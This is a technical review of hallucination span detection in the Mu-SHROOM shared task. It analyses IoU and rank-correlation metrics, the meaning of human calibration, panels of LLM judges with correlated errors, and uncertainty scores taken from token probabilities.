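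The organisers also found that prompted language models tended to have lower correlations than other systems. Entries whose scores on the two metrics diverged help in judging whether this reflects a weakness of prompting.

### A correlation of 0.42 and an IoU of 0.03

Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025), in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, on 400 English examples they generated with ChatGPT. Their entry ranked 24th on correlation (0.422) and 42nd on IoU (0.032). They attribute the low IoU to the difficulty of finding exact boundaries.

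Boundary errors are unlikely to explain a score this low. In the ten-word example, a detector that marks words six to eight instead of five to seven is off by one word at each end but still has an IoU of 0.5. To score 0.032, a detector has to miss nearly everything, and marking every character would have scored ten times as high. Yet the correlation of 0.422 means that the detector's probabilities ranked much of the text correctly.

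Detector A has the same profile. If ModernBERT's scores seldom passed the cutoff, the entry would have contained almost no marks. An entry with no marks scores 1 on each answer without a majority hallucination and 0 on the others, so if five of about 150 answers had no majority hallucination, its IoU would be 0.033. This is a guess, because Bala and colleagues don't report how much text their detector marked. They report a precision of 0.49, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.43, but that precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.51. The reported figures are therefore probably averages over the hallucinated and sound classes, so we can't tell much from them about how many hallucinated tokens the detector caught.

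Kobus and colleagues had the same problem. They found their token classifier "globally under-confident" at the usual cutoff of 0.5, and raised its IoU by lowering the cutoff. *Enoki* (2026), published after the competition, introduces a detector that checks extracted claims. It tunes cutoffs on training data for its other benchmarks but uses 0.5 on Mu-SHROOM, which has no labelled training set. Its Mu-SHROOM comparison of methods that output probabilities therefore also has this problem, because the results depend partly on where each method's scores lie relative to 0.5.

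### First place with a correlation of 0.01

Kobus and colleagues had the opposite result in Spanish, where their prompted Gemini system won with an IoU of 0.53 but had a correlation of 0.01. The prompt asked for hallucinated text in a structured format, and a separate program located that text in the answer. The paper reports only IoU results and mentions no graded scores for this system.

Even if the team sent only marks, the automatic conversion to ones and zeros is unlikely to explain its low correlation. Detector B's list is exactly what the conversion produces, and it scores 0.90. Spanish had six annotators, which allows finer vote shares and lowers the highest correlation that yes-or-no answers can reach, but not nearly enough to explain the team's score. If ten words had ten different vote shares and only the top two had a majority, marking those two would still give a correlation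 of 0.70.

The winning entry was far from perfect, so it is fairer to compare it with a detector that has a similar IoU. The one that marks words six to eight has an IoU of 0.5 and, after conversion, a correlation of 0.39. Real answers differ from this example, and a few could have correlations near zero, but a few such answers would not explain an average of 0.01 over a whole test set.

Converted marks can combine a high IoU with a correlation of zero in one way. If a minority of annotators marked something and the detector marked nothing, the IoU is 1 and the correlation is 0. Such answers would have to make up about half of the Spanish test set to account for the result. But the organisers had picked answers that seemed to contain errors, and Kobus and colleagues wrote that their methods still needed testing on data with "a significant part of non-hallucinated answers".

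More likely, the entry included the graded list but left it empty. The program builds a list from the marks only when the graded list is missing, so it would not have built one here. An empty list gives every character a score of 0, so the correlation is 1 on an answer that no annotator marked and 0 on every other answer. One or two unmarked answers in a test set of about 150 would produce an average of 0.01. A list with the same number on every character would have the same effect.

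If this is right, the 0.01 correlation doesn't measure how well Gemini could rank words by doubt, because it wasn't asked to rank them. This would also weaken the organisers' finding about prompted systems. Teams that prompted a model for spans had no natural source of graded scores, and some of their low correlations may come from how they assigned scores in their submissions.

### Numbers made up to fill the graded list

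Chen and colleagues tried to give every span a graded score. Their first system was a version of the LLaMA-3 language model trained to label each token as the beginning of a hallucination, the inside of one, or neither. These labels marked the spans but didn't give a probability for each span, so the team used the softmax value at the span's last token as its score. The softmax value is the model's output for one label after its outputs for all labels are scaled to sum to 1. The team chose the last token partly because it slightly improved the correlation.

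Chen and colleagues used prompted models for their later systems. They understood from the organisers that twelve people had annotated the English and Chinese answers, so they told the models to give each span a value between 1/12 and 1.

| System | Chinese IoU | Chinese correlation | English IoU | English correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, prompted | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5, prompted | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
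| Gemini V2, prompted | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3, prompted | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-3 tagger | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Mark everything | 0.48 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

In both languages, Claude 3.5 had a higher IoU than the tagger but a lower correlation, which fits the pattern the organisers described. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, beat the tagger on both measures, so a prompted model can still score well on correlation.

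The tagger's English correlation nearly equals that of o1, even though the spans it marked were clearly worse. The improvised softmax values may partly explain this, but giving the same spans a probability of 1 might have produced an equally high correlation. Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison. The softmax values come from training on yes-or-no labels in other datasets, and their calculation doesn't involve a group of annotators.

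Chen and colleagues blame the low correlations partly on the probability scores, because a model that makes one judgment cannot reproduce the votes of twelve people. They considered having one model judge each answer twelve times and counting its votes, but that was beyond their budget. The ten-word example suggests that the scores were a smaller problem than the spans. If detector B gave words five, six and seven scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, it would give the highest score to the least certain of the three words, but its correlation would fall only from 0.90 to 0.86. With twelve annotators, a detector can make more ranking errors, but poor scores on good spans would still be unlikely to lower the correlation to 0.08.

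The spans were often too long. Chen and colleagues report that the models tended to mark whole sentences. They argue that this is closer to how people judge truth. When they scored the systems by sentence, Claude 3.5 detected the most hallucinations, while o1 raised fewer false alarms. A detector that marks nearly every sentence of an answer treats nearly every character the same, so a rank correlation has little variation to measure. Its IoU is also close to that of marking everything, as Claude 3.5's was in Chinese.

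A team can also mark spans reasonably well but submit misleading graded scores. Ballout and colleagues describe the accuracy of their spans as moderate, yet their correlations were mostly negative. Spans that overlap well with the labels normally give a positive correlation when converted to scores, so the team would probably have had higher correlations if it had submitted only its spans.

### Is it "human calibration"?

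The Mu-SHROOM organisers describe the rank correlation as a measure of "human calibration". The term comes from Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, where it has a stricter meaning. A model is calibrated to human judgment on an item if the probability that it gives to each label equals the probability that a human would choose that label. For a hallucination detector this means

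$$s_c = \Pr(\text{an annotator marks } c)$$

for each character $c$. Detector A violates this condition badly and has a correlation of 1.

Baan and colleagues propose three measures. One compares the entropy (the spread) of the model's probabilities with that of the human votes. Another, RankCS, is the share of items on which the model puts the possible labels in the same order as the annotators. The strictest, DistCE, is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which for a yes-or-no label is simply

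$$\text{DistCE} = |s_c - v_c|.$$

Mu-SHROOM's Spearman correlation ranks the characters of a text against each other, which none of these measures does. RankCS also uses rankings, but it ranks the labels within one item. With only two labels, it checks whether the detector and the annotators are on the same side of 0.5. Detector A is on the same side as the annotators for seven of the ten words, and detector B for all ten. The average DistCE is 0.19 for detector A and 0.07 for detector B. By both measures, detector B, which gives only yes-or-no answers, is better calibrated to human judgment than detector A, which has the perfect correlation.

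So the organisers' description is wrong as a matter of definition, but a good correlation is still useful evidence that a detector tends to give higher probabilities to the words that more annotators marked. If the order is right, a later correction can often fix the scale. Some participants share the confusion. Chen and colleagues define the $d_i$ in Spearman's formula as a difference between probability values, but it is a difference between ranks. Their definition would make the measure sensitive to scale. A year later, *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) still describes the correlation as "confidence calibration". For that competition, Vázquez and colleagues kept the correlation and changed IoU to count every character with a value above zero.

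The organisers had a good reason to avoid the usual calibration measure, ECE against the majority label. Baan and colleagues tested it on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. An ideal predictor that reproduced the human vote shares exactly had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a trained classifier. The ideal predictor was always right about the majority but reported less than full confidence wherever people disagreed, which ECE counts as an error. Temperature scaling, which adjusts how extreme a model's probabilities are, cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22.

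DistCE would be a poor replacement on most of the Mu-SHROOM data, however, because it needs a good estimate of the true vote share. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to these measures, notes that this takes many annotations per item, and most Mu-SHROOM languages had three. If one annotator in five would mark a word, three annotators will all leave it unmarked 51% of the time. The score with the smallest expected absolute error is therefore 0, and a detector that gave the correct 0.2 would do slightly worse. Squared error avoids this problem because its expected value is smallest at the true share $q$, whether the label comes from one annotator or from $n$. With $n$ independent annotators, the unavoidable penalty for disagreement shrinks from $q(1-q)$ to $q(1-q)/n$, and it is the same for every detector, so it does not affect their ranking. The Brier score against vote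 shares could therefore have tested the claim of human calibration with the labels and scores that the organisers already had.

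## Panels of language models whose votes are averaged

Chen and colleagues wanted to ask one model for twelve judgments per answer and count its votes, but couldn't afford it. Several other teams built similar detectors, which copy the way the organisers made the graded labels but use language models in place of annotators. In the 2024 competition on whole texts, *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024) had already averaged the votes or probabilities of three models.

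Each judge is a model with a particular prompt. It reads the question and the answer and picks out the phrases it considers unsupported. A program then converts those phrases to their character positions in the answer, so that marks of different lengths can be compared. Each character's score is the share of judges that marked it.

Suppose five judges read "Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011". Three mark "2011", one marks "debuted in 2011" and one marks nothing. The score is 0.8 on "2011", 0.2 on "debuted in" and 0 on the name.

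### Five systems as five annotators

*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, had the best average rank in Mu-SHROOM. Its detectors work in three stages.

The first stage retrieves text from the web through Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a search service. The query is either the question or a set of claims taken from the answer. Searching for the claims can find evidence about side remarks in the answer that a page on the main question would not mention.

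The team tried three ways of detecting unsupported content, each with its own way of mapping the result back to spans:

- In text extraction, a model compares the answer with the retrieved text and copies out the unsupported phrases. A string search then locates them.
- In graph verification, a model turns the retrieved text into a network of entities and relations and checks the answer against it fact by fact. Another prompt asks which words expressed each false fact.
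- In minimal revision, OpenAI's o1 corrects the answer with as few changes as possible. A program compares the two versions and marks every word that o1 deleted or replaced.

| English test set | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction, no retrieved text | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Text extraction | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Graph verification | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Minimal revision | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The team read graph verification's output and found that it did badly because the model often attached false facts to the wrong words, though the facts it flagged as false were reasonable.

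The team also used MiPROv2, a program that generates new instructions and worked examples for a prompt, tests them on labelled answers, and uses the results to choose what to try next. For GPT-4o in English, this raised IoU from 0.55 to 0.61 and the correlation from 0.50 to 0.55. Optimising for correlation did not produce a higher correlation than optimising for IoU.

None of this produces a good graded score. The extraction prompt asked for a probability with each span, but the team distrusted these numbers because models are overconfident and because the probability of an error is different from the share of annotators who mark it. The second reason is stronger here, since rank correlation ignores scores that are all too high by the same factor. Overconfidence would matter if it made the scores nearly identical, and the prompt may have encouraged that, because its only worked example gave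 a wrong capital city a probability of 0.99.

The team therefore treated five of its systems as annotators and used the share that marked each character.

| English test set | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, text extraction | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| o1, minimal revision | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, prompt optimised for IoU and correlation | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, prompt optimised for overlap with the closest annotator | 0.60 | 0.55 |
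| GPT-4o-mini, spans found by comparing versions | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| All five combined | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Counting votes raised the correlation by 0.10 over the best single system's, but the gain was smaller elsewhere. Compared with the best single system in each of the 14 languages, the panel had a higher correlation in ten, the same in three and a lower one in Farsi. Its IoU was lower in ten languages, including English. The multilingual results give the panel an English IoU of 0.58 instead of 0.61, so the small IoU gain in the table is doubtful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel because nobody could have known beforehand which single system would do best in each language.

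### One model in twelve roles, and one model sampled five times

In *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Liu and Chen (2025) used a single model for all their judges. Another model invented twelve roles suited to checking the question, and the judge model annotated the answer once in each role. The judge first wrote its own answer, then compared the given answer with its own and with a summary of a Wikipedia article. It marked errors by copying out the text with brackets around them, because language models are poor at counting character positions. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the English IoU from 0.34 to 0.40.

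An experiment in one language cost $10 with GPT-4o and $0.15 with DeepSeek-V3, so Liu and Chen used DeepSeek-V3 for all but two languages. Their entries ranked higher on correlation than on IoU, which they attribute to imitating crowdsourcing. But ranks also depend on the other entries, several of which had poor graded scores. Liu and Chen did not compare twelve runs with a single run, or varied roles with a repeated prompt.

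*Swushroomsia at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) used several models and gave each one three prompts. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) had one model propose spans and three others give each span a probability. A span counted as hallucinated if their average probability was at least 0.7. Four models took turns proposing the spans.

This method averages graded scores rather than yes-or-no votes, so three verifiers that each give 0.6 produce the same result as three that give 1, 0.8 and 0, even though only the first three agree. The verifiers also can't add errors that the proposer missed. The choice of proposer mattered a lot in Italian, where IoU was 0.48 with Qwen-2.5-Max and 0.74 with GPT-4o, but very little in English, where IoU ranged from 0.51 to 0.53. Hikal and colleagues give no results for a proposer without verifiers, so the verifiers' contribution is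 unknown.

*BALANCE* (2026) replaces the average with a coordinator that reconciles a strict judge and a lenient one. Its IoU on the Arabic Mu-SHROOM data was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Hikal and colleagues' winning entry. Newer models may account for some of that gain, and IoU doesn't test the graded scores.

In *SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Rykov, Olisov and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison of one judgment with several. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 84,334 examples to copy an answer with tags around the hallucinated spans. They then changed only how they obtained the scores from this model.

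| Validation set | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One output, every marked span scored 1 | 0.468 | 0.436 |
| One output, scored by the probability of the opening tag | 0.470 | 0.434 |
| Share of five random samples | 0.492 | 0.470 |
| Share of five deliberately varied outputs | 0.534 | 0.500 |

The model's own probability for the opening tag was no better than a constant, which supports the Santa Cruz team's distrust of it. Repeated sampling helped, especially with diverse beam search, which builds several outputs side by side and penalises them for resembling each other. Ten varied outputs did slightly better than five when the penalty was weak, but worse when it was strong. On the test set, the correlation was 0.57 with five varied outputs and 0.51 with a single output.

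### Committees for texts about images

In the 2026 competition, the judges were vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, combined five judges from four model families. They fine-tuned four of them on different samples of the training data to make their errors less alike, and gave the fifth only worked examples. Each judge marked spans and stated whether one, two or three annotators out of three would agree. The score is

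$$s_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} z_{jc}\,p_{jc},$$

where $z_{jc}$ is 1 if judge $j$ marked character $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{jc}$ is the judge's stated agreement of 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A character that only one judge marks can therefore score at most 0.2. The submitted version also set the score to 0 unless at least two judges had marked the character.

| Correlation on held-out data | English | French | Italian | Chinese |
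|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Five judges, one vote enough | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Five judges, at least two votes | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Five judges, at least three votes | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Averaging alone did worse than the best single judge in three of the four languages. The panel beat that judge in all four only when a character needed at least two votes to count. About two-thirds of the characters that any judge marked had just one vote, and most annotators had left those characters unmarked. Ehsan and colleagues chose the two-vote rule on this same data, but it also beat a three-vote rule in every language on the competition's test set.

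Vázquez and colleagues describe another panel, from the team TÜRKSAT, whose entry led in English. The team's early systems averaged the judgments of several large models. Later ones replaced the panel with Qwen token classifiers trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the output of larger ones. The team also combined several of these classifiers. Distillation reduces the compute needed to run the detector, but a classifier trained on the panel's judgments will also learn its mistakes. If several classifiers learned from the same panel, their agreement adds little evidence that the panel was right.

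### When all five judges are wrong together

A panel's score estimates the share of similar models and prompts that would mark a word. That share is different from the probability that the word is wrong, even when the judges make mistakes independently.

Suppose one word in ten is hallucinated, and each of five judges has a 20% chance of misjudging any word. The third column below shows how often words with each score are hallucinated if the judges err independently. The last column shows the same rate if all five give a single judge's verdict on 40% of words and err independently on the rest.

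| Judges who mark the word | Score | Hallucinated, independent errors | Hallucinated, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 1 | 99% | 42% |

With shared errors, most of the words that score a perfect 1 are not hallucinated. They are also less likely to be hallucinated than words with four votes, because a split vote proves that the judges weren't copying one another. Real judges share errors less neatly than this, so four votes may not be stronger evidence than a unanimous vote in practice, but a score of 1 can still overstate the probability that a word is hallucinated.

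Such errors could easily arise in these systems. The Santa Cruz systems all read text from the same search service. If that text dated Chance the Rapper's debut to 2011, all five could accept the date, and the score would be 0. Liu and Chen's twelve runs shared both a Wikipedia summary and a model, and prompting the model to act as a music historian doesn't give it facts it never learned.

Statisticians summarise the loss as an effective number of votes. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors,

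$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their judgments were scored against the majority label from 100 annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%.

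*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so choosing better models doesn't make a panel's errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller models, each used with two prompts to make ten judges, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5.

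A more independent panel is not always more accurate. Adding weaker models to the three leading ones raised the effective number of votes to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority verdict from 93.3% to 91.5%. Some evidence also supports varying the prompt. On one dataset, two prompts to the same model shared no more errors than two different models did, though on another they shared more. Both Kohli and Hossain and colleagues studied whole texts, and the correlations may be different for marked spans.

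A small panel also gives coarse scores. Five equal votes can only average to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. An editor who wants to check every word with more than a 5% chance of being wrong can't set that cutoff, because every cutoff from 0 up to just below 0.2 selects the same words. Twelve runs allow 13 values, and Ehsan and colleagues' stated agreement allows up to 16. But more possible values don't necessarily add information, because if twelve runs of one model always agree, every score is 0 or 1.

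### The annotators' share as the target

The case for panels is much stronger when the score is meant to predict the annotators' vote share. Let $h$ be the share of annotators who marked a word and $m$ the share of all comparable judges who would mark it. With $n$ judges drawn independently from that group, the expected squared error of the panel's score is

$$(m-h)^2 + \frac{m(1-m)}{n}.$$

If the models' votes split in the same proportion as the annotators', the first term is 0. For a word that a third of annotators marked, one yes-or-no judge then has an expected squared error of 0.22, so even a perfect imitation of one annotator would predict the group's split poorly. Averaging the votes of five judges reduces the expected error to 0.04.

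Members of the Santa Cruz team tried labeling the English validation set by hand. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.40 with the graded labels, and the best member reached 0.48, compared with 0.55 for the team's best system. The team calls this "better-than-human accuracy", but it compares individual people with the votes of a group, and pooling the members' marks too would have been fairer. The members also lacked the reference pages that the original annotators had used, and may have followed different guidelines.

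Adding judges reduces only the second term of the formula. If 90% of models would mark a word that 10% of annotators marked, the first term stays at 0.64 however large the panel is. Figures published by Ehsan and colleagues can be used to check how far models and annotators differ. They grouped about 761,000 characters by how many judges marked them and reported the average number of annotators who marked the characters in each group. Dividing that average by three gives the annotators' share.

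| Judges who marked the character | Share of judges | Share of annotators | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 633,649 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 86,999 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 19,838 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 9,171 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 5,968 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.69 | 5,260 |

The panel's vote shares are in the right order at every step, which is good evidence that the judges' disagreement carries information about the annotators' disagreement. However, they don't match the annotators' shares, since a unanimous panel corresponds to only 69% of annotators. Ehsan and colleagues multiplied each vote by the judge's stated agreement, so the scores they submitted are lower than these plain vote shares.

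Rescaling could correct most of the table but not its first row, which covers text that none of the five judges marked. The average there is only 0.04, but the row includes so many characters that it contains about 45% of all the annotators' marks. Many of those marks may reflect one person's choice of where to end a span, since at least 80% of the hallucinated characters in this dataset were marked by only one annotator. Others may be real errors that all five judges missed, which get the same vote share of 0 as sound text.

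## Scores taken from a language model's own uncertainty

A language model writes by giving a probability to every token that could come next and choosing among them. A detector can use these probabilities by giving a chosen token a high hallucination score when its probability was low. This requires no reference text or labelled data, and hardly any extra computation because the model already produced the probabilities when it wrote the answer. A panel of language models requires more computation because it has to judge every answer several times.

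A token's probability is how likely the model is to continue the text with that token, and many things besides doubt about a fact can lower it.

### Two ways to write one date

Suppose a mixtape came out on 3 April 2012, and a model has written "The mixtape came out on". The table gives invented probabilities for the next word.

| Next word | Probability | How the sentence would go on |
|---|---|---|
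| April | 0.40 | April 3, 2012 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 3 April 2012 |
| May | 0.16 | May 3, 2012 |
| the | 0.20 | the internet |

If a detector scores each word as one minus its probability, "April" scores 0.60 and "3" scores 0.76, even though both begin the correct date and the model assigns a probability of only 0.16 to a wrong date. The rest of each score reflects uncertainty about how to write the date and whether to give one at all.

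*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* proposes a measure that removes both of these. Claim-conditioned probability compares the candidates that agree with the chosen word with all the candidates that make the same kind of claim:

$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradictory meaning})}.$$

Here the ratio is 0.64/0.80 = 0.8, so the score is 0.2 whichever way the model writes the date. In practice, a separate entailment model has to sort the candidates, and it is given the sentence only up to the candidate word. It would have to classify "came out on 3" and "came out on April" as beginnings of the same date. On claims from biographies written by Mistral 7B, the method still had a higher AUROC (0.66) than the plain probability of the claim (0.59). The paper does not cover calibration.

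Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, replace the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Their method treats two candidates as contradictory if they tend to appear near the same words, as "699" and "499" do in prices. It gives little weight to hesitation between "an" and "the". They combine this with token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many candidates. On claims from MUCH and Mu-SHROOM, the combination raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, from 0.452 for entropy alone to 0.476. *SAGE* (2026) criticises token entropy because it reflects ambiguity in wording. The small gain suggests that this ambiguity is only part of the problem with token entropy, unless the Wikipedia statistics miss most cases of it.

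No correction for wording helps when a model assigns a high probability to an error. If its training texts often repeat a wrong year, the model may give that year a probability of 0.97. The error's score, one minus that probability, is then 0.03, far below the 0.60 for the correct "April".

### A few wrong words among many

Most tokens in an answer contain no fact that could be wrong. In a test on trivia answers, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) found that a randomly chosen token fell inside the factual answer only 3.9% of the time. *BALTO* (2026) found that hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of an average response to financial questions.

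Averaging token probabilities over a whole response can hide an error. Suppose that in a 100-token response, three wrong tokens each have a probability of 0.05 and the other tokens each have 0.9. The geometric mean is 0.83. A correct response whose tokens all have a probability of 0.8 would look less certain, perhaps only because its wording is unusual.

Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them penalises longer claims. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.60, so a ten-token claim gets an uncertainty score of 0.40 even though each token was likely. Claim-conditioned probability also uses a product, but it ignores function words such as "the" and "in". Ignoring them raised its AUROC by 0.03.

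### Ask a Local: surprise to a specialist

*Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) compares how improbable a word is under several models. Its example is a sentence that names Philip II, instead of Charles II, as the last Habsburg king of Spain. Many models assign a low probability even to the correct name. But a model trained on Spanish text should assign "Philip" a lower probability than other models do, and it should not show the same gap for "Charles".

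The method uses small models that each specialise in one language, plus one for general knowledge and one for mathematics. It works in these steps:

1. Each model gives every word a surprise value, the perplexity of the word's most surprising token. Perplexity is the inverse of the token's probability.
2. The method rescales each model's values so that the words of the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes the models comparable, on the assumption that the question contains no hallucinations.
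3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, gives each specialist $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$ for its relevance to the question.
4. The word score combines the gap between relevant and other models with the surprise of all of them.

With $s_j(w)$ as the rescaled surprise of word $w$ under model $j$, the score is

$$H(w) = \beta\,\text{KL}\big(L(w)\,\|\,F(w)\big) + (1-\beta)\sum_j s_j(w),$$

where $L$ weights the models by relevance and $F$ gives more weight to the less relevant ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Tuning on the English validation data set $\beta$ to 0.496.

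To get spans, the method selects every word whose score is more than 0.016 standard deviations above the answer's mean. Llama then expands each of these words to a full phrase, such as a name or a clause. Each phrase's graded score is the $H$ of the originally selected word, and where phrases overlap, the method averages their scores.

The cutoff is almost exactly the mean of an answer's word scores, so it changes with each answer. Unless all the words have the same score, an answer of ordinary length will have at least one word above the cutoff, even if the answer is correct. The method can therefore leave an answer without hallucinations unmarked only if Llama names no phrase. Marking such answers rarely lowered the method's score on Mu-SHROOM, because few answers there were free of hallucinations.

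Creo and colleagues tested localisation directly, on all 14 Mu-SHROOM languages. The IoU and rank correlation were 0.42 and 0.42 in Italian, 0.30 and 0.24 in English, and 0.13 and 0.11 in Chinese. The baseline that marks every character has a higher IoU in English and Chinese, but its correlation is 0, so the positive correlations are better evidence that the scores contain some information. The results cover only the combined score, so they can't show whether comparing specialists, the method's main idea, adds anything to ordinary surprise.

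The study did not measure calibration. Creo and colleagues call the graded score a probability of being hallucinated, but $H$ can fall outside the range 0 to 1, as can Vemula and Krishnamurthy's sum of entropies.

### Lowest Span Confidence: the weakest pair of words

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, need only one response and the probabilities of its tokens. They average the token probabilities within each word to get a word confidence $q_k$, then average each pair of neighbouring words. The response's score comes from the lowest pair:

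$$R = -\log \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}.$$

Suppose the words of "Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011" have confidences of 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The adjacent pair with the lowest mean is "in 2011", at 0.6, so $R$ is 0.51. Qiao and colleagues describe the pair mean as a local statistic, not as the probability of a word or a sequence.

Averaging over pairs of neighbouring words stops one rare but correct name from dominating the score, but it also makes single-word errors harder to find. If "in" had a confidence of 0.90 and "2011" only 0.01, their mean would be 0.455, which is higher than the mean for two neighbouring words at 0.4 each.

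The table compares the pair with other ways of summarising the same probabilities. The first column averages results for four models on four question-answering datasets, where an answer counts as correct if it is similar enough to a reference answer. RAGTruth and FELM are collections of responses that people checked for errors.

| AUROC for whole answers | Question answering | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
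| Average over all tokens | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Least probable token | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Least confident word | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Least confident pair of words | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Least confident sentence | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The pair beats both the average and the least probable token in every column. But the best unit depends on the data. Single words do slightly better on question answering, and whole sentences do clearly better on RAGTruth.

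Answer length may explain part of the method's advantage on question answering. A longer answer has more pairs, so the lowest value among them tends to be lower. At a cutoff that caught 80% of wrong answers, the method also flagged 30% of the correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% of those in the longest. A long correct answer is also less similar to a short reference, so automatic labeling may mark it as wrong. On RAGTruth, which has human labels, Qiao and colleagues compared hallucinated and sound responses of similar length from the same task. The hallucinated response had the higher score in 52.3% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

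Most of the tests are on whole answers, but one measures localisation on the 411 hallucinated RAGTruth responses. The least confident word pair overlapped a human-marked span in 14% of them. The average IoU was 0.014, partly because two words can't cover much of a long span. The least probable token overlapped a marked span in only 1% of responses.

The method succeeded on a response containing the claim that France "opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", which its source did not support. It picked out "opposed Indian" and ranked the response among the riskiest 0.1%. It failed on a response with unsupported instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs. The probabilities were high throughout that response, and the method ranked it among the safest 1%. The method is generally weak at detecting hallucinated responses with high average confidence. At a cutoff that flagged 10% of sound responses,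 it caught 9.4% of hallucinated responses of this kind, about as many as random flagging would have caught.

Qiao and colleagues chose a cutoff on one question-answering dataset and applied it to the others, where it gave a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on correct and incorrect answers) of 69%. This tests whether one cutoff transfers between datasets. They did not measure calibration, which is whether a score matches the frequency of errors.

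### Why a score for the whole response cannot locate an error

Lowest Span Confidence turns local scores into one score for the response. *CORTEX* (2026) does the same with its highest token score, which makes sense because one bad word is enough to make an answer wrong. Deriving span scores from a response's score is harder. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) criticise broadcasting, which means copying a response's score to each of its spans.

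Broadcasting a response's score to its spans gives every span the same score, so AUROC within that response is exactly 0.5. This is true even if the response's score is perfect, because knowing that three of twenty claims are wrong isn't enough to identify which three.

Measures that pool spans from many responses can hide the problem. The calibrated detector in the halving example gave a score of 0.8 to ten words, eight of which were hallucinated, and 0.2 to ten others, two of which were hallucinated. If each group of ten came from a single response, the pooled AUROC would be 0.80 and the ECE 0, but the scores would not help an editor choose which word to check in either response, because every word in a response would have the same score. Mu-SHROOM's rank correlation, which is computed separately for each answer, would be 0 on both.

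Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows how misleading pooled results can be. The table gives pooled results for responses from Qwen3-14B, an open model. SelfCheckGPT compares a response with ten others from the same model, and HaloScope is a classifier that uses the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes for each token.

| Detector | One score for the whole response? | AUROC | Rank correlation |
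|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | no | 0.603 | 0.097 |
| SelfCheckGPT | yes | 0.808 | 0.471 |
| HaloScope | yes | 0.834 | 0.501 |
| SpanUQ | no | 0.939 | 0.685 |

The two broadcast scores do much better here than token entropy because they identify the responses that contain more errors. Unlike token entropy, they can't rank the spans within a response.

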